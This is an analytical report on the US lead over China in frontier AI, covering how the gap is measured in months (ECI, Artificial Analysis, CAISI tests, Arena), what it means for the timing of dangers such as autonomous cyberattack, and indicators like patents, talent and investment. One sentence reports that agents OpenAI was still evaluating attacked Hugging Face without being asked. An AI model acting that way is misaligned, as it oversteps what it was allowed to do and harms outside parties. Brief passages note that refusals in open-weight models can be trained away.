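# Whether a country's lead in AI can be assumed to last, and what the lead means for the timing of AI risk

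## What a national lead in AI is and why risk estimates depend on it

A country leads in artificial intelligence (AI) when its developers reach a given level of capability before those of any other country. The size of the lead, or the gap, is the time the next country needs to reach the same level. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached at a given date. In November 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro set the frontier on the scale of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. In 2026 the United States leads on most measures and China follows. Many forecasts of dangerous AI, and many proposals to slow its development, assume that this order will last.

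An analyst estimating when an AI system will first be able to carry out a whole cyberattack unaided has to extend a trend of past progress, and must choose which country's trend to use. That capability is a danger threshold, a stated point at which a system could cause severe harm. While American developers lead, the American trend gives the earliest date at which such a system would exist anywhere, and the Chinese trend gives the date at which a second government would have one. If Chinese developers overtook the American ones, the earliest date would come from the Chinese trend, and the analyst would have less information to work with. By 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

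The choice matters because the dates may be so near that half a year is a large error. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in April 2026 that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months rather than years away.

### Three claims in one assumption

The assumption that the lead can be relied on contains three claims:

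1. The leader stays ahead.
2. The leader stays ahead by a useful margin.
3. The follower's progress does not depend on the leader's.

Whether the leader has stayed ahead so far depends on how the lead is measured. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. But Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, as summarised by the trade publication MeriTalk, reports that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. The survey uses data from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The United Nations University (UNU) notes that four American and two Chinese laboratories were within 25 points of each other on Arena in March 2026. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model 25 points ahead wins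 about 54 votes in 100. An analyst who relied on those votes would already have to give up the claim that the leader has stayed ahead. However, the votes are weak evidence for dating a danger threshold, because people's preference between two answers has little to do with whether a model can break into a network.

A lead is useful if it leaves enough time to do something that needs doing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months helps a good deal with fixing bugs, but it would be much less useful to a legislature that had yet to draft a law.

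People also disagree about how quickly a new AI capability adds to a country's power. Anthropic expects a government to deploy one within weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues against this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He says electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and AI will probably spread slowly too. If he is right, a lead of some months hardly changes the balance between states. His argument applies less to misuse, because a small group doesn't need to reorganise an army to use a capable model.

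The third claim may be false even if the other two hold. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their makers could not draw on American advances. A follower that relies on the leader's advances slows down when the leader does. This matters for pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In his view, the size of the lead limits how much pacing is possible. An analyst who extends the American and Chinese trends separately will find that a long American slowdown gives China the lead, but this may not follow if the Chinese trend depends on the American one.

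### How developers build, test and copy models

Developers train AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. Compute is the computing power these chips supply for training and running models. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes research on global problems, a shortage of compute led four Chinese engineers to fly from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers full of chips from the American company Nvidia. They carried their training data in suitcases, with 15 hard drives in each, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

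Chinese companies had to go abroad for chips because of export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to other countries. American rules forbid Nvidia to sell its best chips to Chinese companies, but for years they let those companies rent the same chips elsewhere. The US Department of Commerce has since tightened the rules on renting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

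A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, PortBench tests software engineering. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, built it and keeps its tasks private so that no developer can train a model on them. Any one benchmark covers a narrow skill, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale of general capability. On this scale, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, and Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released two months earlier, scores 145.

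Distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The developer asks the stronger model a great many questions and records the answers, along with the steps of reasoning where they are visible, to use as training data. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months for this purpose. Anthropic is a competitor, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Distillation is only one part of fast following, which covers all the ways a follower saves effort by trailing the leader. A laboratory that waits a few months can also buy the same training data for less, read about methods that others have shown to work, or steal secrets.

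A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets. Most developers in the United States keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Perplexity, an American company, trained R1 further to remove its censorship. Someone else could remove a model's refusal to help with weapons in the same way, and the original developer could not stop them.

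In automated AI research, AI systems do a large share of the work of building better AI systems. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its next generation. Two months later, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation should set speed limits to prevent the full form of this process, in which each generation builds the next. Ding is more doubtful, citing a team of three OpenAI engineers who had AI write an entire software product and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up its bad code.

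### Whose lead, and in what

A national lead in AI is the gap between one country's best model and another's, whichever companies made them. A country can therefore keep its lead even when no single laboratory stays ahead for long. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google DeepMind at the end of March 2025 and back to OpenAI in mid-April, but the United States held it throughout.

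Ranks are a poor guide for the same reason. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and ninth by the middle of September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models in between. Those releases could have pushed Kimi K3 down six places without moving the frontier very far. The number of companies near the frontier does affect how easily the lead could be lost. Tom's Hardware reports that late in 2026 nearly every Western frontier laboratory stood between the best American model and the best Chinese one on that index, so a pause by one American company would not on its own have put China in front.

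A model's nationality is partly a convention. Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and a Chinese company's model counts as Chinese even if the company trained it in Malaysia on American chips. Classifying models by the developer's home country usually suits risk analysis, because that country's government has the most direct power over what the developer does.

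Research output is different from capability. China leads the world in patents, publications and the installation of industrial robots, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Fortune* from the Stanford survey. These measures may help predict capability some years from now, but they do not establish when a model will cross a danger threshold. Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, likewise argues that China's strength in each of talent, electricity and data is real or at least arguable, but that commentators often mistake it for strength at the frontier.

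Epoch AI dates a model by its public release. ChinaTalk points out that this probably understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models internally for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Its author adds two months to the lead for this reason, as a personal estimate. The date a company first runs a model internally can matter more for risk than the release date, because the model can do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do.

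### From a lead to a date

Suppose that the danger threshold is the ability of Mythos Preview to find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. The lead then separates three dates:

1. April 2026: the leader has the capability, and one company decides who may use it.
2. October or November 2026: the follower has it as well, if the gap is six to seven months.
3. The day on which an open-weight model reaches the same level: everyone has it who can pay for the chips to run it, and no government can recall it.

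A longer lead delays the second date but not the first. With a gap of 12 to 24 months, the follower would reach the threshold between April 2027 and April 2028. The third date depends on what developers choose to publish. Most Chinese companies have released their best models with open weights, and while they do so, the second and third dates are nearly the same. Anthropic sees signs that these companies are now keeping their best models closed, which would lengthen the time between the two dates.

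The average lag between models can be a misleading guide to when a particular model will be matched. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Counting four months from April suggests that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in August 2026. Yet that autumn, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent to be some months away. An average lag in general capability may not hold for a particular skill such as hacking, and a comparison of public models can miss one that its developer shares only with partners.

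The usual estimates measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has today. The second line of the timeline depends on the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. The two gaps are equal only if the follower keeps pace. If chips run short or distillation becomes harder, a follower that is now seven months behind may take a year to reach the leader's current capability.

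### The positions of 2026

Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, the source of the Arena comparison, states that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", and Axios wrote in July that Kimi K3 had nearly erased the American lead. Others see a steady gap of roughly half a year. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, and CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. Anthropic believes that the United States could widen its lead to one to two years by 2028 if it enforced export controls more strictly and stopped distillation. Qian, who asked in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer, argues that the size of the lead matters less than how people perceive it.

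Some of these positions are compatible. Anthropic's figure is a forecast that depends on policy, and it comes from a company that competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to restrain. The forecast assumes a present gap of at least several months. Qian also accepts that Chinese models lag, and disputes only what people conclude from it. But the claim that the gap has closed contradicts the estimate of seven or eight months, unless the two camps are measuring different things.

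## Measuring the gap between countries in months

The two camps are indeed measuring different things. In July 2026, one index put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about six weeks behind the American frontier, and another put it about five months behind. Neither calculation contains a mistake. They use different scales, and the choice of scale is only the first of four steps in any estimate of the gap:

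1. Choose a scale that ranks models from different years by capability.
2. Date each model, usually by its public release.
3. Take the follower's best score and find out when the leader first reached it.
4. State a range, because the scores are uncertain and new models arrive in jumps.

### From test results to a scale

No single benchmark can measure the gap for long. In tests that CAISI (2026) ran in April 2026, the American model GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems, so that set can no longer distinguish it from a better model. Older models all score close to zero on harder tests, so those tests can't distinguish them from one another. To compare models from several years, an analyst has to link the results of many tests, and no model has been tested on all of them.

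Item response theory does the linking. Psychologists developed it to work out the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In its usual form, the chance that a model succeeds on a test is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the test and a is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it 88% of the time. The curve flattens towards both ends, so going from 95% to 98% takes about as much added capability as going from 50% to 73%. A steeper slope means that the test separates models of similar capability more sharply. Nobody observes capability, difficulty or slope directly. A computer looks for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to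 the real ones.

The ECI applies this formula to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and each model gets one capability score. CAISI uses a simpler version that works with individual tasks and gives every task the same slope.

The units of such a scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no margin of error, which suggests that these two models fix the scale. The scale is useful for timing because the record score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this ability had gained only 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a gain of one point takes about 26 days.

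In early 2026, the Artificial Analysis index was a weighted average of ten tests of economically useful work, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article about a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Artificial Analysis chooses the tests and sets the weights itself.

### Kimi K3 as a worked example

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a provisional ECI of 155.5 for it from the first published test results. That score falls between those of two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The American frontier therefore passed Kimi K3's level 4.4 to 5.3 months before Kimi K3 came out, and this delay is the backward-looking gap.

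The same calculation can use trend lines instead of neighbouring models. scaling01 drew a line through each country's record-setting models and found that the two lines were 6.1 months apart. Trend lines reduce the effect of chance differences in release dates, but they can also hide a real change of pace, and a single strong model such as Kimi K3 hardly moves them.

Epoch AI has since published its own score for Kimi K3, which is 157.3 in its data of 1 September 2026. This is higher than the provisional figure but still between the scores of the same two American models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is unchanged. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier reached 157.3 around 10 February, 5.1 months before Kimi K3.

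That range reflects only the spacing of American releases. The score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of 154.7 to 159.7. Reading both ends off the same trend line gives a gap of 3.1 to 7.3 months. This range is rough, and probably too wide because errors in different models' scores are partly correlated. Still, a one-month difference between two estimates is too small to be meaningful.

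To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had scored that model only on its own version of the ECI, so scaling01 converted that score to about 161. The line through Chinese records reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot AI's own trend reaches 161 in December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement.

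The forward-looking gap is longer because Mythos Preview scored above the American trend when it appeared, and the Chinese trend rises no faster than the American one. Epoch AI's later figures give no clear reason to shorten the forecast. They raise Kimi K3's score by 1.8 points, but they also raise the score of Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 takes to be a smaller relative of Mythos Preview, from about 160 to 162.5.

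Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Those models were 49 and 37 days old when Kimi K3 was released, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

| Scale and method | Kimi K3's gap in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, Epoch AI's score on its frontier trend | 5.1 |
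| ECI, distance between the two countries' trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, forward to the level of Mythos Preview | 11 (8.7 to 14.4) |

### Why the indices disagree about Kimi K3

The content of the tests explains a good part of the difference. By scaling01's count, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 came from short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over several steps. Kimi K3 is strong at these but weaker at research-level mathematics. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

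The two indices also treat difficulty differently. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average, so a point gained on an easy test counts as much as a point gained on a hard test with the same weight. The ECI estimates how hard each test is, so success on hard tests raises a model's score more. Scaling01 concludes that the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness and that the ECI is the better measure of general capability. This seems right for estimating when risks will arise.

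Moonshot AI's own results looked even better for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company reported and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyberattacks, biology or very long documents.

Much of the public reaction relied on measures that made the gap look small. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the commanding American lead was gone, citing Arena votes in which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to something near "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. That fits the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap was five to seven weeks, but not the ECI.

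A provisional ECI based on the first few benchmarks needs a wide margin of error. Kimi K3's was 155.5. Before those benchmark results came in, scaling01 had predicted 158.3 from the model's Artificial Analysis result, and that prediction turned out closer to Epoch AI's later score.

### Why a percentage is not a length of time

The Stanford survey's figure of 2.7% comes from Arena ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464 (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

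But the percentage is arbitrary, because under the usual formula only the difference between two ratings affects the expected votes. A difference of 39 points means that the American model is expected to win about 56 votes in 100. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, people would vote the same way, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%.

To turn a difference in scores into months, an analyst also needs to know how fast the leader was improving. A 3% gap on the ECI at a score of about 155 is a little under 5 points. The leader gains that many points in four months at 14 points a year, but would have needed nine months at the older pace of 6 points a year.

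Percentage-point differences on ordinary benchmarks are also a poor measure of the gap, because they vary with the test. In CAISI's tests of April 2026, GPT-5.5 led the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by 3 percentage points on one mathematics test and by 34 on PortBench, although the two models were the same distance apart in time on both tests.

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a second percentage, putting the performance gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the result. The figure can't refer to Arena ratings, because the Stanford survey had already found a 2.7% gap there in March, and Heffernan reports that DeepSeek-R1 trailed by just 5 points in February 2025. Whatever scale the figure uses, we would need to know how fast models improve on that scale to convert it into months.

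### The main estimates

Epoch AI calculated its average of seven months by comparing models day by day. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, it took the best Chinese model available and looked back to the last day on which the best American model was no more than one ECI point ahead of it. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

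CAISI's estimate of about eight months comes from its own testing of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose nearest American match was GPT-5, then about eight months old. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

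DeepSeek's own results suggest a gap of about two months rather than eight. On the benchmarks the company chose to report, its model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The estimated gap therefore depends on who chooses the benchmarks.

CAISI's other evaluations do not give a general gap in months. In December 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On one well-known software engineering test, it scored 56%, against 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Claude Opus 4. On one mathematics test it scored 93%, ahead of GPT-5 at 92% and Claude Opus 4 at 82%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 an aggregate cyber score well below those of the best American models. That score comes from a single benchmark of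 41 tasks, so it can't show how many months behind the model is in general capability.

### Why 8 points came out as four months

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models appear to contradict each other. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months, but Epoch AI gives the lag as four months.

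The difference comes mostly from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI recalculated all the scores from many random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model can meet this standard even when the best estimate of its score is clearly lower. When Epoch AI required the best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

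Part of the remaining month probably comes from how the method handles jumps. It counts from the last day before a better closed model came out, which gives the shorter end of a range like the one calculated for Kimi K3. For planning, six months is the better central estimate, and four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

The same choice of rule may also explain why two Epoch AI studies found different lags. The earlier study, of open-weight models, found an average lag of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while the comparison of countries found seven months over nearly the same period. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, so the two figures ought to be close, but the comparison of countries used a much stricter test, allowing a difference of just one point.

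### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its findings serve American policy. The President's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI says its work includes advancing American leadership in AI. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Readers have reason to ask whether CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed its government.

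The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it reproduced the developer's score on one test to check that it was running the model properly. It has also published findings that favour the Chinese side. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

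The weights are more open to criticism. CAISI gives each of its five fields the same weight, however many tests the field contains. Mathematics has three tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on all of them. Cyber skills and abstract reasoning have one test each, and DeepSeek scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on the first and 46% to 79% on the second. Two of its worst results therefore make up two fifths of the total, and its three best comparisons share one fifth. CAISI also estimated part of the cyber result from a smaller sample. Different weights could well have produced a gap under eight months.

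The ECI is a useful check on CAISI's estimate because nobody sets its weights by hand and it relies mainly on public tests. Epoch AI also finds the two models nearly level, scoring DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150. CAISI's weights and private tests are therefore unlikely to account for much of the eight-month gap.

The larger problem is that DeepSeek V4 Pro may not have been China's best model. CAISI said only that it was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released four days earlier, scores 151 on the ECI and was 5.0 to 6.4 months behind the American frontier. The two models' margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain. But a figure nearer six months than eight is probably a better estimate of the gap between the countries in the spring of 2026.

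### Which way the errors push

Several errors make the American lead look smaller than it is. One is ignoring the time that models spend inside a company before release. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. But an unreleased model doesn't always affect the backward-looking gap. For Kimi K3, that gap depends on when American laboratories first had a model of its level, so the models they had yet to release in July don't affect it. The correction is the time that OpenAI held GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro before release, minus the time that Moonshot AI held Kimi K3.

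Training aimed at known tests also tends to hide part of the lead. Developers everywhere do this, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls it the industry standard at a remarkable number of laboratories, many of which buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. If everyone did it equally, the measured gap would hardly change. But Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and thinks it plausible that developers of open-weight models aim harder at the public ones. Private tests remove most of this error, but outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes or for a bias towards one country's models.

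Weak elicitation, which means failing to get the best performance out of a model, can make the measured American lead too large or too small. CAISI limits how much text a model may read and write during a task, and a tight limit does more harm to models that need more steps to reach an answer. If Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than its American rivals, as scaling01 believes, such a limit would exaggerate the American lead. Tests of the public versions of American models would show a smaller lead in the same skills, because a model scores nothing on a task it refuses. UK AISI and CAISI therefore turned off the American models' safeguards before comparing them with Kimi K3.

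The choice of Chinese model can exaggerate the lead, as it may have done with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and so could an evaluator's national interest. But the errors that shrink the measured lead are probably larger. ChinaTalk allows two months for unreleased models, and the choice of tests alone changed the measured gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro by six months. The choice of tests matters much less for an estimate based on the ECI, which had placed that model next to GPT-5 without CAISI's private tests.

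### The course of the gap since 2023

For most of 2023 and the first months of 2024, no Chinese model matched GPT-4, so the gap grew by a day every day until it reached 14 months. It then fell quickly. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, a month after OpenAI's o1, and no Chinese developer has come closer to the frontier on this measure. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people still judge Chinese AI by the shock of that release.

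The following table applies one method to the Chinese models that set national records on the ECI. It uses scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 and measures each gap on the Chinese model's release date, using the American models that scored just above and just below it.

| Release | Chinese model | ECI | Months behind on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
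| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 144.8 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The gaps in the first two rows are shorter than the four-month minimum that Epoch AI reported from its December 2025 scores. Epoch AI revises old scores as new results come in, and a change of one or two points can move a gap by months when few models have nearby scores. In the later rows, the gap appears to have narrowed by roughly two months between November 2025 and July 2026. This narrowing is likely but not certain, because the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score is larger than the change.

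The gap also looks smallest just after the follower releases a new model. On 15 July 2026 China's best model was still Qwen3.7-Max, and the American frontier had passed its level seven months earlier. The next day Kimi K3 cut the gap to between four and five months. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 on the ECI, and the gap measured from GPT-5.4 Pro had grown back to almost six months. Much of the change between 15 and 16 July was the normal effect of a new release, so comparing only those two days would make the American lead seem to have collapsed.

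The gap on the Artificial Analysis index appears to have widened in the autumn, from 5 points in June to 18 on 27 November 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51. Tom's Hardware reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

The two readings are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests between them. Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, an article in an investment newsletter, explains that the firm moved to tougher questions that developers had not seen. On the new tests, the leading Claude model scores 58 points and Moonshot AI's newer Kimi model scores 46. If Tom's Hardware's figures come from the same version of the index, the leader then gained 7 points while the best Chinese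 model gained one. That would mean the gap really widened, and it would also fit the suspicion that the old tests had overstated Chinese models' abilities.

Tom's Hardware projects a gap of up to nine months. It starts from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and assumes that new obstacles to distillation will widen the gap. To convert the 18 points into months, someone would have to run older American models on the new tests and find when one first scored 47. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That comparison covers only one pair of models and predates Claude Fable 5.2, but it is a better starting point than nine months for estimating the gap at the end of 2026.

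## What papers, patents, talent and money say about who leads

Capability scores describe models that already exist, so to judge which country will lead in five or ten years, analysts use slower-changing indicators such as papers, patents, researchers and investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) provides a full set of figures for papers, patents and models. The figures below are for 2024, except those for models, which were released in 2025, and patent citations, which accumulated over many years.

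| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI papers | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI papers | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited | 46 | 41 |
| Share of AI patents granted | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Share of citations to AI patents | 51.9% | 29.8% |
| Patents still uncited after ten years | 19% | 44% |
| Notable models | 50 | 30 |

An indicator is useful for estimating AI risk if it would have predicted which country would build the most capable models. American developers have had the top models on the ECI since 2023, so an indicator that put China ahead in those years failed, at least as a short-range guide.

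### Papers and patents

China publishes more than twice as many AI papers as the United States. But so many countries publish AI research that the count is a poor measure of strength in frontier models. India's share, 7.6%, is also higher than the American one, yet India is not among the seven countries and territories whose notable models Stanford HAI charts for 2025. The count covers only papers in English, and 39% of them have no known country. If the papers with no known country were distributed among countries like the rest, China's share would be about 29% and the American share 12%.

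Citations show how much other researchers use a paper. On average, American papers are cited about one and a half times as often as Chinese ones. Among the 100 most cited papers of each year, the American total fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the Chinese total rose from 33 to 41. This trend would have been a poor guide to the American lead in models, which grew to 14 months by May 2024 and shrank only afterwards. Shifts in citations may come a few years before shifts in the lead in models, but four yearly figures are too few to test that.

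Papers are a weak guide mainly because the organisations that build the best models publish little of what they know. Companies made 92% of the notable models of 2025 but wrote only six of the 100 most cited papers of 2024, down from 19 two years earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are missing from Stanford HAI's list of 15 leading sources of such papers. Developers also kept the training code secret for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Foreign competitors can read anything a laboratory does publish the day it comes out, so a country gains no lasting lead from its papers alone.

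Patents were an even worse predictor. The American share of AI patents fell from a peak of 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1% in 2024, and during that decline American companies built the first GPT-4-class models. Wilkins, in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, cites the patent shares as one reason for concluding that China is clearly taking the lead. A patent is a legal claim to an invention, often a narrow application. The examples in the Stanford index include a Chinese method for dividing computing resources among online services and an American system for mapping natural hazards, neither of which would make a general model more capable.

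Patent citations favour the United States, partly because American patents make up a larger share of older patents, which have had longer to collect citations. But a much smaller share of American patents are still uncited after ten years, a measure that compares patents of the same age. Countries differ in their citation habits, however, and Stanford HAI notes that researchers dispute how well citations measure technological impact.

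### Counts of notable models

The country that leads in AI also has the most notable models, but this is partly a result of how Epoch AI selects them. It picks the models by hand, and one of its criteria is that a model advanced the state of the art, so a country with the best models will tend to have more entries.

A company's number of notable models is a poor guide to whether it is ahead. Alibaba had 11 in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, although Anthropic's best models were more capable. Moonshot AI had only three, but it went on to build China's strongest model of July 2026.

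Using Epoch AI's newer data, Stanford HAI finds that the number of model releases fell in every major region. The Next Web (2026) reports that China's count doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, but it probably compares an old edition of the data with a new one. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, which raises the counts for past years.

### Where researchers train and where they work

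80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China. Many then left. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Counting researchers by where they studied therefore credits China with many of the people who build American models.

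Chinese laboratories have trouble attracting these researchers back. Qian puts Chinese pay at roughly an eighth of what American laboratories offer, and researchers in China have less compute for trying out ideas. Some prominent people have still returned, including Moonshot AI's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. Staff numbers are also a poor guide to the size of the gap. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, though earlier that year it had come closer to the frontier than any other Chinese developer.

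The study of 100 researchers covers only people who had already moved, so it can't show how many graduates now stay in China from the start. 80,000 Hours reports that more and more do. Stanford HAI finds that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers moved to the United States from all countries in 2025 than in 2017, with about half of the fall in the last year. Its data leave out researchers in China, so they can't show whether China gained what the United States lost.

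A weaker inflow of talent takes a long time to matter. The United States gained a net total of about 325 AI authors and inventors a month at the peak in 2022, and 26 a month in 2025. Even the peak rate adds only about 3,900 people a year, less than 2% of the 220,520 already working there. The newcomers may be better than average, which would make the loss greater than the drop in headcount, but it would still build up over years.

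### Private and state investment

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Business Today, citing the Stanford index. Wilkins puts China's at $12.4 billion, about one twenty-third as much. Stanford HAI cautions that the Chinese figure probably understates total spending because the state funds AI through other channels.

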